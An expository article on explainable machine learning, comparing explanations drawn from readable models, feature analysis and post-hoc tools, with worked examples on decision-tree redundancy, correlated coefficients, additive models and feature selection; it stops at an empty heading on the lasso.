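# Where explanations of machine learning models come from: the learned model, feature analysis, or a separate tool

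## The three sources and the terms for comparing them

An explanation of a machine learning model is an account, meant for a person, of how the model gets from its inputs to its answer. People ask for explanations because many accurate models, especially deep neural networks, have far too many parts for anyone to follow. The field that studies this problem is called explainable artificial intelligence (XAI). *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) traces the abbreviation to 2004. It reviews more than fifty surveys of the field and finds many classifications of its methods, which overlap considerably.

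One way to sort explanation methods is by the source of the explanation, which can be the learned model itself, an analysis of the input features, or a separate tool applied after training. The source affects how well the explanation matches what the model does and how easily a reader can understand it.

### Learner, model and input feature

In supervised learning, a program learns from examples whose answers are already known. Each example is a record, and each field of the record is an input feature. In *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019) describe a table with age in years, height in centimetres and weight in kilograms, where one record might be (35, 160, 70). Input features can also be strings in a text or pixels in an image. The target is the answer to predict, which can be a category or a number.

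The learner is the algorithm that works through the records, and the model is what it produces. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, write the relation as an optimisation problem. Given n records with input features xᵢ and known answers yᵢ, the learner looks for

h* = arg min (1/n) Σ S(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where h ranges over all the models the learner could produce and S measures the error of a single prediction. The result, h*, is the model, and it is the model that answers when a new patient or picture comes in. The distinction matters because someone can know exactly how a learner works and still have no idea what a particular network does with a particular patient.

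A transparent model is simple enough that a person can take its structure as the explanation. The usual example is a small decision tree, which reaches an answer through a few yes-or-no tests. A black box is a model whose logic a person cannot follow, either because its structure is too complex or because its owner withholds it.

When the explanation comes from the learned model, the model itself is readable and the reader examines it directly. When it comes from feature analysis, someone works out which input features are relevant to the target or to the model's answers, and the reader concentrates on those. When it comes from a separate tool, a second procedure examines the finished model and produces something new to represent its logic, such as a simpler model, a set of scores or a highlighted picture.

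### From six approaches to three

The division goes back to Rosenfeld and Richardson's 2019 survey of human-agent systems, meaning systems in which people and software work together, such as tutoring programs and self-driving cars. They list six ways to generate an interpretation. It can come directly from a transparent algorithm, for instance one that learns trees or rules. It can come from selecting or analysing input features, before or after someone builds the model. The other four are post-hoc tools, which start work once learning is over:

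- a model tool explains the model's behaviour on all records, often through a simpler tree or rule list;
- an outcome tool explains one prediction;
- a visualization tool draws the connection between input features and output, for example by marking the part of an image that counted most;
- a prototype tool picks similar records out of the data and offers them as examples.

Two years later, Rosenfeld (2021) cut the list to three in *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a short paper mainly about four proposed scores for explanations. He kept the transparent algorithm and feature analysis, and combined post-hoc model, outcome and visualization tools into one approach, which he thinks is possibly the most common of the three. He does not mention prototypes there, but the 2019 survey had already put them among the post-hoc methods, so they belong with the separate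 tools.

The shorter list leaves out the distinction between explaining a whole model and explaining one prediction. That is reasonable for a list of sources, since the distinction applies to every source. For example, a person can read an entire decision tree or only the branch that applies to one patient.

### The notation and what it leaves open

Rosenfeld and Richardson use six letters. R stands for the records, F for the input features and T for the target. L is the algorithm that predicts T from R and F. The interpretation, I, is a function that takes all of these and returns a representation of L's logic. The explanation, E, is the human aim of the whole exercise, a user's understanding of L by way of I. They put it together as

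E = I(L(R × F, T))

A global explanation uses all the records and covers every outcome. A local one covers a single outcome t for a single record r.

The formula blurs two distinctions. L stands for both the algorithm that learns and the thing "created from a set of training records", which is the model. Burkart and Huber keep the two apart, and their usage is safer, because a faithful account of the learner doesn't help someone who wants to know about the model. The equals sign is also too strong. It makes the explanation identical to the output of I, yet in the surrounding text two users arrive at different values of E from the same I. It is better to use "interpretation" for what appears on the page, such as a rule list or a set of scores, and to count an explanation as successful only when somebody understands the model better. In ordinary use "explanation" covers both, which usually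 does no harm.

Four further definitions describe how the interpretation relates to the model and to the reader.

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which the logic in the interpretation resembles the logic of the model.

*Explicitness* is the degree to which the intended user understands the interpretation. For example, a table of regression coefficients can be explicit for a statistician but not for a patient.

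*Transparency* requires that the interpretation be readily understandable and that its logic be, in effect, the model's own. A decision tree with thousands of rules meets the second requirement, since its rules are exactly the model's own logic, but it isn't transparent because nobody can understand that many rules.

A *justification* is a reason why the user should accept a decision. It doesn't have to reflect how the model reached that decision, so it doesn't have to be faithful. A loan program could justify a refusal with a sound argument about debt that played no part in its calculation.

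The word "fidelity" is confusing because these papers use it in different senses. Rosenfeld and Richardson treat it as an older name for faithfulness. In the 2021 paper, Rosenfeld uses it interchangeably with transparency, which blurs the difference between matching the model and being easy to read. Burkart and Huber use it for how well a surrogate, a simple model trained to imitate a black box, agrees with the black box's answers. A plainer name for this is output agreement, the share of inputs on which the two models give the same answer. It is probably popular because it is easy to calculate. But two models can give the same answers based on different input features, so high output agreement does not guarantee faithfulness.

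### How the sources rate

Rosenfeld and Richardson plot their approaches on a chart with explicitness on one axis and faithfulness on the other. The table below is based on the reasons they give in the text.

| Source | Approach in the 2019 list | Explicitness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model | Transparent algorithm | High, if the model is small | High |
| Feature analysis | Selection or analysis of input features | Can be very high alongside a readable model | Can be very high alongside a readable model; may be lower when done independently of the model |
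| Separate tool | Model and outcome tools | Can be very high for any kind of user | Lower, since the tool's logic need not be the model's |
| Separate tool | Visualization | Often low for non-experts | Low, with exceptions |
| Separate tool | Prototypes | Often higher than visualization | No higher than visualization |

These ratings are the judgement of two well-read researchers, not measurements. The survey presents the chart "only as a guideline", with arrows to show that a particular implementation may do better than its class. According to a later chapter, there are no accepted measures for the qualities of an interpretation, and it is an open question what a scale for faithfulness would look like. The four-page version, *Why, Who, What, When and How about Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (Rosenfeld and Richardson, 2020), reprints the chart with the same caution and no new data.

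Some entries are better supported than others. A readable model is faithful to itself by definition. The low faithfulness mark for separate tools is a generalisation, and the survey allows that in the best case such a tool does recover the model's actual logic. The survey is slightly inconsistent on explicitness. It calls transparent algorithms the most explicit method, then gives "the highest level of explicitness" to simple trees that imitate a black box. This matters little, because a tree is equally easy to read however it was produced.

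The mark for feature analysis is the least well supported. Rosenfeld and Richardson call these methods faithful because the analysis happens in conjunction with L. Filters, however, which they think are the methods best suited to explicit interpretations, score each input feature from the data alone. Such a score may describe the data very well, but whether it also describes the model will vary from case to case.

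### Other ways of dividing the field

It is more common to divide explanations into two groups. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) separates transparency, which concerns how the model works, from post-hoc explanations, which concern what else we can learn from the model. Within transparency, he distinguishes between understanding the entire model, its individual parts and the training algorithm. He adds that the division is not absolute, because some post-hoc analyses try to establish the significance of a model's parameters, which he counts as an aim of transparency.

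Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, apply much the same split to about 400 publications. They recognise six kinds of post-hoc explanation: text, visualization, local explanation, examples, simplification and feature relevance. They therefore count scoring the input features as a post-hoc technique, and they describe it as an indirect way to explain a model.

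Other authors divide explainability by stage of the work. *The Need for Standardized Explainability* (2020) distinguishes pre-modelling explainability, which studies the input, from explainability of the model's inner workings and from post-modelling approximation and reporting. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, report similar schemes from 2022 and 2023 but find that few surveys cover explaining the data. The stages can be hard to apply. *The Need for Standardized Explainability* puts DeepLIFT under pre-modelling, although that method compares the contributions of neurons in a network and so requires an existing network. *Causality-Inspired Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that dividing methods into before, during and after the model omits several that build domain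 knowledge into training, and that current approaches concentrate on understanding predictions at the expense of understanding the model.

Papers differ in what "before" and "after" refer to. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) uses them relative to inference, when a trained model processes an input. Decision trees are readable before inference, post-hoc tools reconstruct an explanation afterwards, and a middle group produces readable intermediate states during it. Rosenfeld and Richardson use the terms relative to the user's task, so an explanation "before" is one the user sees before the system acts.

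The middle group is hard to classify neatly. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) describes concept bottleneck models, in which a neural network turns the raw input into features that people can understand, and a simple model, such as logistic regression, uses those features to make the prediction. A person can read the final step directly from the model, but how the network produced the features remains opaque.

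### What a separate class for feature analysis adds

A popular two-way split divides explanations into transparent models and post-hoc tools. The best reason to give feature analysis its own class is that some of it happens before there is a model. Rosenfeld and Richardson cite work that cut nearly 200 input features to 3 before training a neural network. Nobody could read the network's weights, but a user knew that its answer depended on at most three features, without using a tool to probe the trained model. That knowledge has no natural place in the two-way split.

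Treating feature analysis as its own class also raises the question of whether a feature score describes the data or the model, which is easy to miss when scores are grouped with other post-hoc techniques. An input feature can be strongly related to the target yet play no part in a given model.

Feature analysis has no sharp boundary, as Rosenfeld and Richardson acknowledge. They call the approaches "complementary and not mutually exclusive", and their diagram shows feature analysis overlapping most of the others. For example, generalized additive models, which add up one curve per input feature, are transparent models built on feature analysis. The popular post-hoc tools LIME and SHAP score input features, but Rosenfeld groups them with the separate tools.

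Classifying explanations by how they were produced, rather than by how they look, keeps the classes usable. For example, a ranked list of input features may come from the learned model, as the weights of a linear model; from feature analysis, as statistics computed from the records before training; or from a separate tool, as scores obtained by altering inputs and watching the output. The three lists look alike but can rank the features differently.

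### A running example with three input features

A small invented example lets readers check such disagreements by hand. Each record has three input features for a patient, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. A is high blood pressure, B is smoking, and C is taking blood-pressure medication. Only four combinations of values occur in the records, and they are equally common. The model flags a patient when A and B are both 1, and it does not use C.

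| A, B, C | Patient | Share of records | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | Normal blood pressure, non-smoker, no medication | 25% | No flag |
| 0, 1, 0 | Normal blood pressure, smoker, no medication | 25% | No flag |
| 1, 0, 1 | High blood pressure, non-smoker, on medication | 25% | No flag |
| 1, 1, 1 | High blood pressure, smoker, on medication | 25% | Flag |

In these records, everyone with high blood pressure takes medication and nobody else does, so C always equals A. The four combinations in which A and C differ never occur, but the model still classifies them. It would flag a smoker with untreated high blood pressure (1, 1, 0), but not a smoker with normal blood pressure who takes the medication for some other reason (0, 1, 1).

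## Reading the explanation from the learned model

The rule in the running example, which flags a patient when A and B are both 1, can be written as most kinds of readable model, including a tree, a list of rules, a weighted sum or a comparison with earlier patients. The reader would then look at a path through the tree, a rule, some coefficients or a few similar cases. Faithfulness is rarely a problem because the reader is looking at the model itself. The usual problem is that the model is too big to read, or that part of it doesn't mean what it appears to mean.

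*Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2020) uses three levels of transparency similar to Lipton's. The same kind of model can fall at different levels depending on its size. A person can't work through a very large set of simple rules unaided, but may be able to work through a neural network with no hidden layers.

### Trees and rules

A decision tree sends each record from the root to a leaf through a series of tests, each on one input feature. The explanation of a prediction is the path, read as a list of conditions that all hold. One tree for the running example tests A first and then, if A is 1, tests B. It has three paths:

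- A = 0: no flag
- A = 1 and B = 0: no flag
- A = 1 and B = 1: flag

A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules, and the program applies the first one whose condition holds. "If B = 0, no flag; otherwise, if A = 0, no flag; otherwise flag" gives the same answers as the tree. The rule that fires looks shorter than a path, but it only applies when every rule above it has failed. The second rule therefore means "B = 1 and A = 0", and someone reading the thirtieth rule has to keep twenty-nine failed conditions in mind. An unordered set of rules avoids this problem, but two rules may fire at once with different answers, and then the reader also needs to know how the program breaks the tie.

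A learned model can be too large for a person to understand by reading it. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) reports a tree with 9,969 nodes and a depth of 60, learned from a public dataset. A patient reader could follow one record down that tree, but nobody could understand the whole tree by reading it.

### Tests that the answer does not need

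Even a short path can include an unnecessary condition that misleads readers. For patient 101, a non-smoker with high blood pressure who takes medication, the tree gives the path "A = 1 and B = 0". B = 0 is enough by itself, because the model never flags a non-smoker. Including A = 1 could easily lead a reader to conclude that high blood pressure helped this patient avoid a flag, when in this model it can only count towards one.

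Izza and colleagues make the idea precise. Take a model κ, a record v and its answer c = κ(v). A set S of input features is sufficient for the answer when, for every possible input x,

if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = c.

A set S of input features is sufficient if the answer stays the same as long as those features keep their values, however the others change. S is an abductive explanation if it is sufficient and no smaller subset of it is. For patient 101, {A, B} is sufficient, but only {B} is an abductive explanation. An explanation for a whole path uses the path's conditions, such as "age at most 25", instead of the record's exact values. A path is redundant if it tests input features that such an explanation can leave out.

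It is tempting to blame the order of the tests. A tree that starts with B does give "B = 0" for patient 101, but then patient 010, a smoker with normal blood pressure, gets "B = 1 and A = 0", where A = 0 would have been enough. Izza and colleagues prove that for some functions no order helps. Their example is

f(x₁, …, xₘ) = x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ … ∨ xₘ

which is 1 if at least one of m yes-or-no inputs is 1. Suppose a tree computes f correctly on every input and never tests an input that can no longer vary. Whichever input it tests first, the value 1 settles the answer and the path ends. The value 0 leaves the same problem with m − 1 inputs, so the tree has to go on testing. It therefore reaches the last input only after m − 1 zeros. If that input is 1, the path contains m tests, yet the final 1 alone is sufficient.

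The argument works for any order, so even the smallest possible tree for f has such a path, which can be m times as long as the explanation needed. The running example is the case m = 2 in reverse, since the answer is "no flag" whenever A = 0 or B = 0.

A second result is that a tree has no redundant path exactly when every path is a prime implicant, meaning that the path's tests together guarantee its answer but would not if any one of them were removed. Izza and colleagues argue that few functions have such a tree and that learners are very unlikely to produce one in practice.

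Their measurements support this. They trained trees on 67 public datasets with Interpretable AI, a recent tool designed to produce readable trees, and with the older ITI. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the Interpretable AI trees were redundant, even though they limited those trees to a depth of six. For the ITI trees, the average was 46.9%. They also checked 24 example trees from textbooks and articles, most of them only two to four levels deep, and found redundant paths in every one.

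Learners that search for the best possible small tree also produce paths with unnecessary tests. In published trees from two of these learners, 55% to 75% of paths had at least one such test. One of the trees classifies tic-tac-toe boards and has a path that tests five squares, although two of them are enough to determine the answer.

A redundant path does harm only if records follow it. In the experiments, these paths covered an average of 20.1% of all possible inputs for Interpretable AI and 37.7% for ITI. Real records may not be spread evenly across those inputs, so the share of real predictions with an unnecessary condition could be higher or lower.

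Trimming helps most with deep trees. On a set of thyroid data, one ITI path had 40 tests, but five or six input features were sufficient. This comparison overstates the reduction, because ITI often tests the same input feature several times along a path. Trimmed explanations can still be long. The three paths tested in the tree with 9,969 nodes kept between 9 and 14 input features.

Trimming a path takes little computing time. The simplest algorithm goes through the input features on the path one at a time. It lets each feature take any value and checks whether a leaf with a different answer can now be reached. If so, it puts the feature back, and otherwise it drops the feature permanently. Removing the redundancy took 0.06 seconds per tree on average for Interpretable AI and 0.29 seconds for ITI. Finding the smallest sufficient set is much harder because the problem is NP-hard, which means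 that nobody knows an efficient method for all cases.

Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if "interpretable" means that explanations are short. But the full path through a tree is an exact record of what the program did, and someone debugging the tree will want all of it. Rosenfeld and Richardson similarly consider raw reasoning traces more appropriate for debugging than for other uses. A doctor will usually be better off with a path trimmed of irrelevant conditions, which can distract from the symptoms that matter.

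The trimmed version isn't always unique, though. One ten-test path in the experiments had 39 abductive explanations, and minimality gives no reason to prefer one over the others. Trimming also happens after training, so it could arguably be classed as a separate tool. Unlike most such tools, it works directly on the tree's structure, and its result comes with a proof.

### Coefficients in logistic regression

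Logistic regression estimates the probability p of a yes-or-no target from a weighted sum:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ

The ratio p / (1 − p) is the odds, so the left-hand side is the log-odds. If xᵢ rises by one unit and the other input features stay the same, the log-odds change by bᵢ and the odds are multiplied by e to the power bᵢ. A coefficient of 0.7, for example, roughly doubles the odds, but the probability less than doubles. A patient at 10% moves to about 18%, and a patient at 50% to about 67%. Readers without statistical training will probably mistake the coefficient for a change in probability.

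The size of a coefficient also depends on the unit. If age is in decades instead of years, its coefficient is ten times larger and the model is otherwise unchanged. Analysts often rescale the input features to a common scale before training. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) point out in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI): From Inherent Explainability to Large Language Models* that rescaling can change the meaning of the inputs, including their units, so it may not make the model easier to interpret.

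The assumption that the other input features stay the same is a more serious problem. Mumuni and Mumuni note that this way of reading coefficients requires uncorrelated input features, which are rare in practice. In the running example, A and C are perfectly correlated because C equals A in every record. Suppose a logistic regression uses the sum −3 + 2A + 2B and flags a patient when the sum is positive. Any amount of weight can move from A to C without changing the model's answer for any record. In the table, the constant is −3 and the coefficient of B is 2 throughout.

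| Coefficient of A (high blood pressure) | Coefficient of C (medication) | Answers on the four recorded patterns | Answer for 1, 1, 0 | Answer for 0, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | All correct | Flag | No flag |
| 0 | 2 | All correct | No flag | Flag |
| 5 | −3 | All correct | Flag | No flag |

According to the coefficients, medication is irrelevant in the first model, raises the risk in the second and lowers it in the third. Each reading is faithful to its own model. All three models fit the records equally well, so the coefficient of medication depends on how the learner resolves the tie. For example, a learner that penalises large squared coefficients gives A and C equal weight, which makes medication look as important as high blood pressure. Correlations in real data are seldom perfect, but when they are strong, a slightly different sample can change a coefficient's sign.

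Statisticians have partial remedies. One in the survey, commonality analysis, divides the variance that the model explains into a part that belongs to each input feature alone and a part that several share. In the example, it would attribute no explained variance to A alone or to C alone, which fairly describes what the records can show. But this is a further analysis on top of the model, so the reader no longer gets the explanation from the coefficients.

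### Additive models

A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces each coefficient with a curve, so the effect of an input feature doesn't have to follow a straight line:

g(E[y | x]) = β₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ)

E[y | x] is the expected answer for the input x, and β₀ is a constant. The link function g is the log-odds when the target is yes or no, and leaves the value unchanged when the target is an ordinary number. Each fᵢ is a shape function, plotted with the feature's values on the horizontal axis and its contribution to the sum on the vertical axis. The reader looks at all the curves for a global explanation. To get a local explanation for one patient, the reader finds the patient's value on each curve and adds up the heights.

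A sum of separate curves can't represent an interaction, in which the effect of one input feature depends on the value of another. Many additive models, known as GA²Ms, therefore include terms for a selected set P of pairs:

g(E[y | x]) = β₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎∈P fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes how these pairwise terms make a model harder to read. A prediction no longer splits into one contribution per input feature, because each pairwise term depends on two features jointly. No single plot shows the full effect of a feature, either. In a GA²M of bicycle rentals, a reader has to combine one curve with seven surfaces to find the effect of the hour.

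The paper proposes a compromise called conditionally additive local models (CALMs). A CALM has one plot per input feature, but a plot can contain several curves, each valid under a simple condition on the other features. In the bicycle model, the plot for the hour has one curve for working days, with peaks at the morning and evening commute, and another for days off, with a single broad peak around midday. Humidity has only one curve because it doesn't interact with any other feature.

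To find the conditions, the learner first trains a black box. For each of the input features that interact most, it then grows a small tree that splits the data into regions where the feature's effect in the black box is nearly constant from record to record. It keeps only the trees that clearly help to reproduce the black box's predictions, then fits the curves to the original data. The finished CALM does not use the black box, but it will lack any interaction that the black box did not capture.

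This seems a good trade-off. With trees of depth two, an input feature has at most four curves, and the paper reports only about eight more curves than in a plain GAM, with accuracy broadly comparable to GA²Ms. In the bicycle model, however, the hour also determines which temperature curve applies, so the prediction can jump at a certain hour even though the hour's own curve is smooth there. The plots mark these hidden jumps with a dotted line and an arrow for the direction, but the reader has to consult the other plots to find the size of the jump.

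### The pneumonia case

The best-known case for readable models began with a study of pneumonia in the mid-1990s. The researchers wanted to predict which patients were at low risk and could take antibiotics at home, and which needed a hospital bed. Rich Caruana, a computer scientist who worked on the study, recalls in *Transparent ML* (2017) that they compared many methods, including logistic regression, rule learning, k-nearest neighbours and neural networks. Neural networks were the most accurate, but the researchers judged them unsafe for patients and used logistic regression instead.

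A talk description, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, gives the reason. Another model trained on the same data was rule-based, less accurate than the neural network but very easy to understand. It learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The doctors thought this was probably a true pattern in the data. They regard asthma as a serious risk factor, so patients with asthma had probably gone straight to hospital, and the intensive treatment had brought their risk below that of other patients.

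A program that used this pattern to decide whom to admit to hospital would have sent home some of the patients most at risk. The neural network was trained on the same records and could well have learned the same pattern, but nobody could check by looking at the network.

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues published an additive model of pneumonia risk in which a separate term showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, lists a history of chest pain, a history of heart disease and an obstructed airway as other conditions that lowered it. He also warns about jumps in a curve at round numbers, which he says almost always come from human decisions or policy.

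For Caruana, whether such a model is correct depends on its use. A health insurer wants to predict who will die given the care that patients normally receive, and the asthma term is right for that purpose. But the model needs repair before anyone uses it to make treatment decisions. The repair is fairly simple in an additive model because an expert can delete or redraw one term without changing the others. Removing asthma from the data and retraining is riskier because correlated features may take over its effect.

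The case is strong evidence that reading a model can uncover a dangerous pattern, but weaker evidence that readable models are safe. The rule accurately described the model, and the model accurately reflected the records. The doctors caught the error only because they knew enough about asthma to object. A reader might easily accept a misleading effect that sounds plausible.

### Equally good models with different curves

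Correlated input features are also a problem for additive models. In the running example, any part of the curve for blood pressure can move to the curve for medication without changing any prediction on the records. Plots make this worse in one way, because readers can mistake a smooth curve for a finding about the world.

Pairwise terms introduce an ambiguity even when the model's answers are completely fixed. Let 1 stand for a flag and 0 for no flag, so that the example model is the product of A and B. We can write it as a single pairwise term with no separate curves, or like this:

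AB = −¼ + ½A + ½B + (A − ½)(B − ½)

The two sides are equal for every input, but blood pressure has no effect of its own on the left and contributes half a point on the right. A convention can determine which version to use. For example, one convention requires a pairwise term to average zero over each of its input features, which puts as much as possible into the separate curves. The right-hand version follows that convention. A reader who doesn't know which convention applies can't tell whether a flat curve means that the input feature is unimportant.

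The choice of pairs is also unstable. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) had several methods choose eight interactions from 100 to 400 samples and compared each method's choices with those it made from 500 samples. For FAST, a standard selection method, only 55% to 60% of the interactions matched. Two analysts with different samples of the same data could therefore publish additive models with noticeably different lists of interactions.

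TabDistill extracts interactions from a large pretrained model by applying a post-hoc tool to it for each record. It then uses the most frequent interactions as terms in an additive model. Its choices matched in 60% to 88% of cases, which is an improvement at most sample sizes, but a stable method can still choose the wrong interactions.

### Nearest neighbours

In k-nearest neighbours (k-NN), the model is the training data and a measure of similarity. To classify a new record, the program finds the k most similar records and gives the most common answer among them. Those k records explain the answer. Explanations of this kind suit fields such as medicine and law, where people are used to arguing from earlier cases. They are mostly local, since nobody can read the whole dataset.

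In the running example, this becomes difficult for a new patient, 110, who smokes and has untreated high blood pressure. If distance is the number of input features that differ, the recorded patterns 010 (no flag) and 111 (flag) are equally close, at a distance of one. The new patient differs from 111 only in medication (C), which the example model doesn't use. If we leave C out of the distance, 111 becomes an exact match and the answer is a flag.

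The two neighbours are easy to understand, but the answer depends on how much weight the distance measure gives to medication. Belle and Papantonis therefore treat k-NN as fully readable only when the similarity measure is simple and the number of variables is small.

### Neural networks built to be readable

Some neural networks include a readable step by design. The main example is the concept bottleneck model, which first computes named concepts, such as a bird's wing colour, and then predicts the target from them. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained such networks on data labelled with both the concepts and the target. A person who spots a wrong concept value can correct it and see how the prediction changes.

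Mumuni and Mumuni distinguish these networks from inherently readable models because someone has to design readability into the networks. In their view, this design makes explanations more faithful, but the added constraints can reduce accuracy.

Explanations based on concepts can mislead when a concept's score also carries information about something else, a problem known as concept leakage. Suppose a network scores chest X-rays for the concept "smoker", and gives 0.9 to smokers with high blood pressure and 0.7 to smokers with normal blood pressure. A reader would see a smoker in both cases, but the network's final step can use the difference in scores to recover blood pressure. Part of the weight on "smoker" is then really a weight on blood pressure.

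The hidden information also affects corrections. If a person changes the smoking score to exactly 1, that information disappears, and the answer may change for reasons unrelated to smoking. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that learned concepts encode information beyond their names and that natural countermeasures do not fully prevent this. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would remove the hidden information in the X-ray example, but mistakes in the rounded concepts can still carry information if they follow a pattern.

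Prototype networks apply the idea of nearest neighbours to parts of images. The network in *This Looks Like That* by Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) learns a set of typical image parts, or prototypes, each linked to a patch of a training image. It scores how closely patches of a new image resemble the prototypes and uses a weighted sum of the scores to choose the class. A reader might see that a bird's head in a photograph matches the head of a known species.

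The network calculates the resemblance in its internal representation, though, and two patches can be close there without looking alike to a person. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this by showing that deliberately added noise and image compression both distorted the similarities. Readers can inspect the weighted sum, as in any linear model, but the claim that one patch looks like another is their own interpretation and may be false.

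### Readable tabular foundation models

Similar designs now exist for tabular data. A tabular foundation model such as TabPFN is a transformer, a type of neural network, trained in advance on a very large number of synthetic datasets. It takes a table of training records with their answers, plus a new record, and predicts the new record's answer in one pass with no further training. These models are accurate, but it is hard to see how they reach their predictions.

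Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replace the final layer of such a model with a weighted average of the known answers:

ŷ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ

Each weight wᵢ depends on the similarity between the new record and training record i, and the weights add up to 1. Ordinary k-NN is the special case in which k records have equal weights and the rest have a weight of 0. On 55 benchmark datasets, the modified model, KernelICL, performed about as well as existing tabular foundation models.

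Miftachov and colleagues describe four levels of readability for this kind of prediction. At the first and lowest level, the function is arbitrary. At the second, it is a weighted average, so the reader can see which training records counted and how much. At the third, the network places new and old records in the same space, so it is meaningful to call them similar. At the fourth, the weight depends only on the distance between the new and old records in that space. They also measure how widely the weights are spread, because an average over five records is much easier to inspect than one over five thousand.

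None of these levels removes the limitation of prototype networks. The average is exact, but the model measures distance in a space computed by a large network, and Miftachov and colleagues acknowledge that their design concentrates the complexity there. A doctor can see which earlier patients determined a prediction and judge whether they are good comparisons. If they seem to be poor ones, the doctor cannot read from the model why it treated them as similar.

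GAMformer, an earlier model, avoids this by using the transformer to read the training table and produce the shape functions of an additive model in a single pass. The opaque network is the learner and the shape functions are the model, so a reader can ignore the network, just as the reader of a decision tree can ignore the program that grew it. In KernelICL, the network is still part of the model and is used in every prediction.

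## Explaining by selecting features for the whole dataset

Trees, regressions and nearest-neighbour models stay readable only while they have few input features. A hospital record may have hundreds of features, and a genetic test may have thousands. Vellido, Martín-Guerrero and Lisboa (2012), in *Making machine learning models interpretable*, argue that almost no problem is interpretable in practice if the analyst keeps every feature. Feature selection chooses a subset of the features for the whole dataset, and this subset can serve as an explanation or as part of one.

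With d input features there are 2ᵈ − 1 non-empty subsets, over a trillion for 40 features, so most methods examine only some of them. *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms* (Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown, 2018) divides the methods into the three usual families. Filters score input features using statistics of the data, without a predictive model. Wrappers train a model on each candidate subset and compare the errors. Embedded methods choose the subset while training the final model.

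### Filters

A common filter score is information gain. It starts from the entropy of the target, which measures in bits how uncertain the answer is before anyone looks at the inputs:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

The information gain of an input feature F is the average drop in entropy once we know the value of F:

IG(T; F) = H(T) − Σ p(f) H(T | F = f)

In the running example, the target is the flag. One patient in four gets a flag, so the entropy is 0.811 bits. When A is 0, no patient gets a flag, so the remaining entropy is 0. When A is 1, half the patients get one, so the remaining entropy is 1 bit. Each value of A covers half the records, so the average remaining entropy is 0.5 bits and the information gain is 0.311 bits. The calculation is the same for B, and C has the same values as A, so all three input features score 0.311.

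The chi-squared score compares the number of records in each cell of a table with the number we would expect if the feature and the target were unrelated:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

Among 100 patients, 25 have both high blood pressure and a flag, compared with an expected 12.5. The score for A over all four cells is 33.3, and B and C again have the same score.

An analyst who uses such scores keeps either the best few features or every feature above a threshold. Neither rule works here, because the scores give no reason to drop C rather than B. Real samples seldom divide so evenly, but A and C are identical columns and always tie, so chance places both above B or both below it. In about half of all samples, there would be fewer non-smokers with high blood pressure than smokers with normal blood pressure, and a filter that keeps the best two features would return A and C.

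A and C are the worst possible pair. C adds nothing to A, and the best model using only these two features is right for 75% of the records, the same as a program that never flagged anyone.

Correlation-based feature selection (CFS) avoids this by scoring whole subsets. It favours features that correlate with the target but not with each other:

merit = k·r₁ / √(k + k(k − 1)·r₂)

Here k is the number of features in the subset, r₁ is their average correlation with the target and r₂ is their average correlation with each other. CFS programs often use other measures of association, but ordinary correlation is enough for the example. Each input feature has a correlation of 0.577 with the flag.

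| Features kept | Joint information gain (bits) | CFS merit | Best possible accuracy on the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one alone | 0.311 | 0.577 | 75% |
| A and C | 0.311 | 0.577 | 75% |
| A and B | 0.811 | 0.816 | 100% |
| B and C | 0.811 | 0.816 | 100% |
| A, B and C | 0.811 | 0.775 | 100% |

The merit is highest for the two useful pairs, "A and B" and "B and C", and it drops when the subset includes a redundant copy. The two pairs have equal merit, and no statistic could distinguish them, because A and C have the same value in every record.

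### Wrappers

A wrapper evaluates a subset of features by measuring how well a particular learner does with it. It can't try every subset, so it needs a search procedure, and the choice of procedure can determine the result. A forward search begins with no features and adds the most helpful one at each step. In the running example, each feature on its own gives 75% accuracy, the same as no features at all, so a forward search that stops when accuracy no longer improves would select nothing. A backward search begins with all three features. It can remove A or C without losing accuracy, but removing another feature would lower accuracy to 75%, so it stops with a useful pair.

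Recursive feature elimination is a backward search that saves time by using the model's weights:

1. Train the model on all the input features that remain.
2. Remove the feature with the smallest weight.
3. Repeat until the list reaches the desired length, or until the error on held-out records rises.

If the learner is a logistic regression that penalises large squared coefficients, A and C share a weight, so each gets less than B. One of them is removed first, and which one is arbitrary. The method could also count as embedded because it ranks features by weight rather than error, but analysts usually run it around a learner, like other wrappers.

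Wrappers take much more computing than filters, and the features they select suit the learner used to select them. A subset that is ideal for a linear model may be poor for a tree. This dependence is an advantage for someone who wants an explanation of one particular model.

### Embedded methods and the lasso

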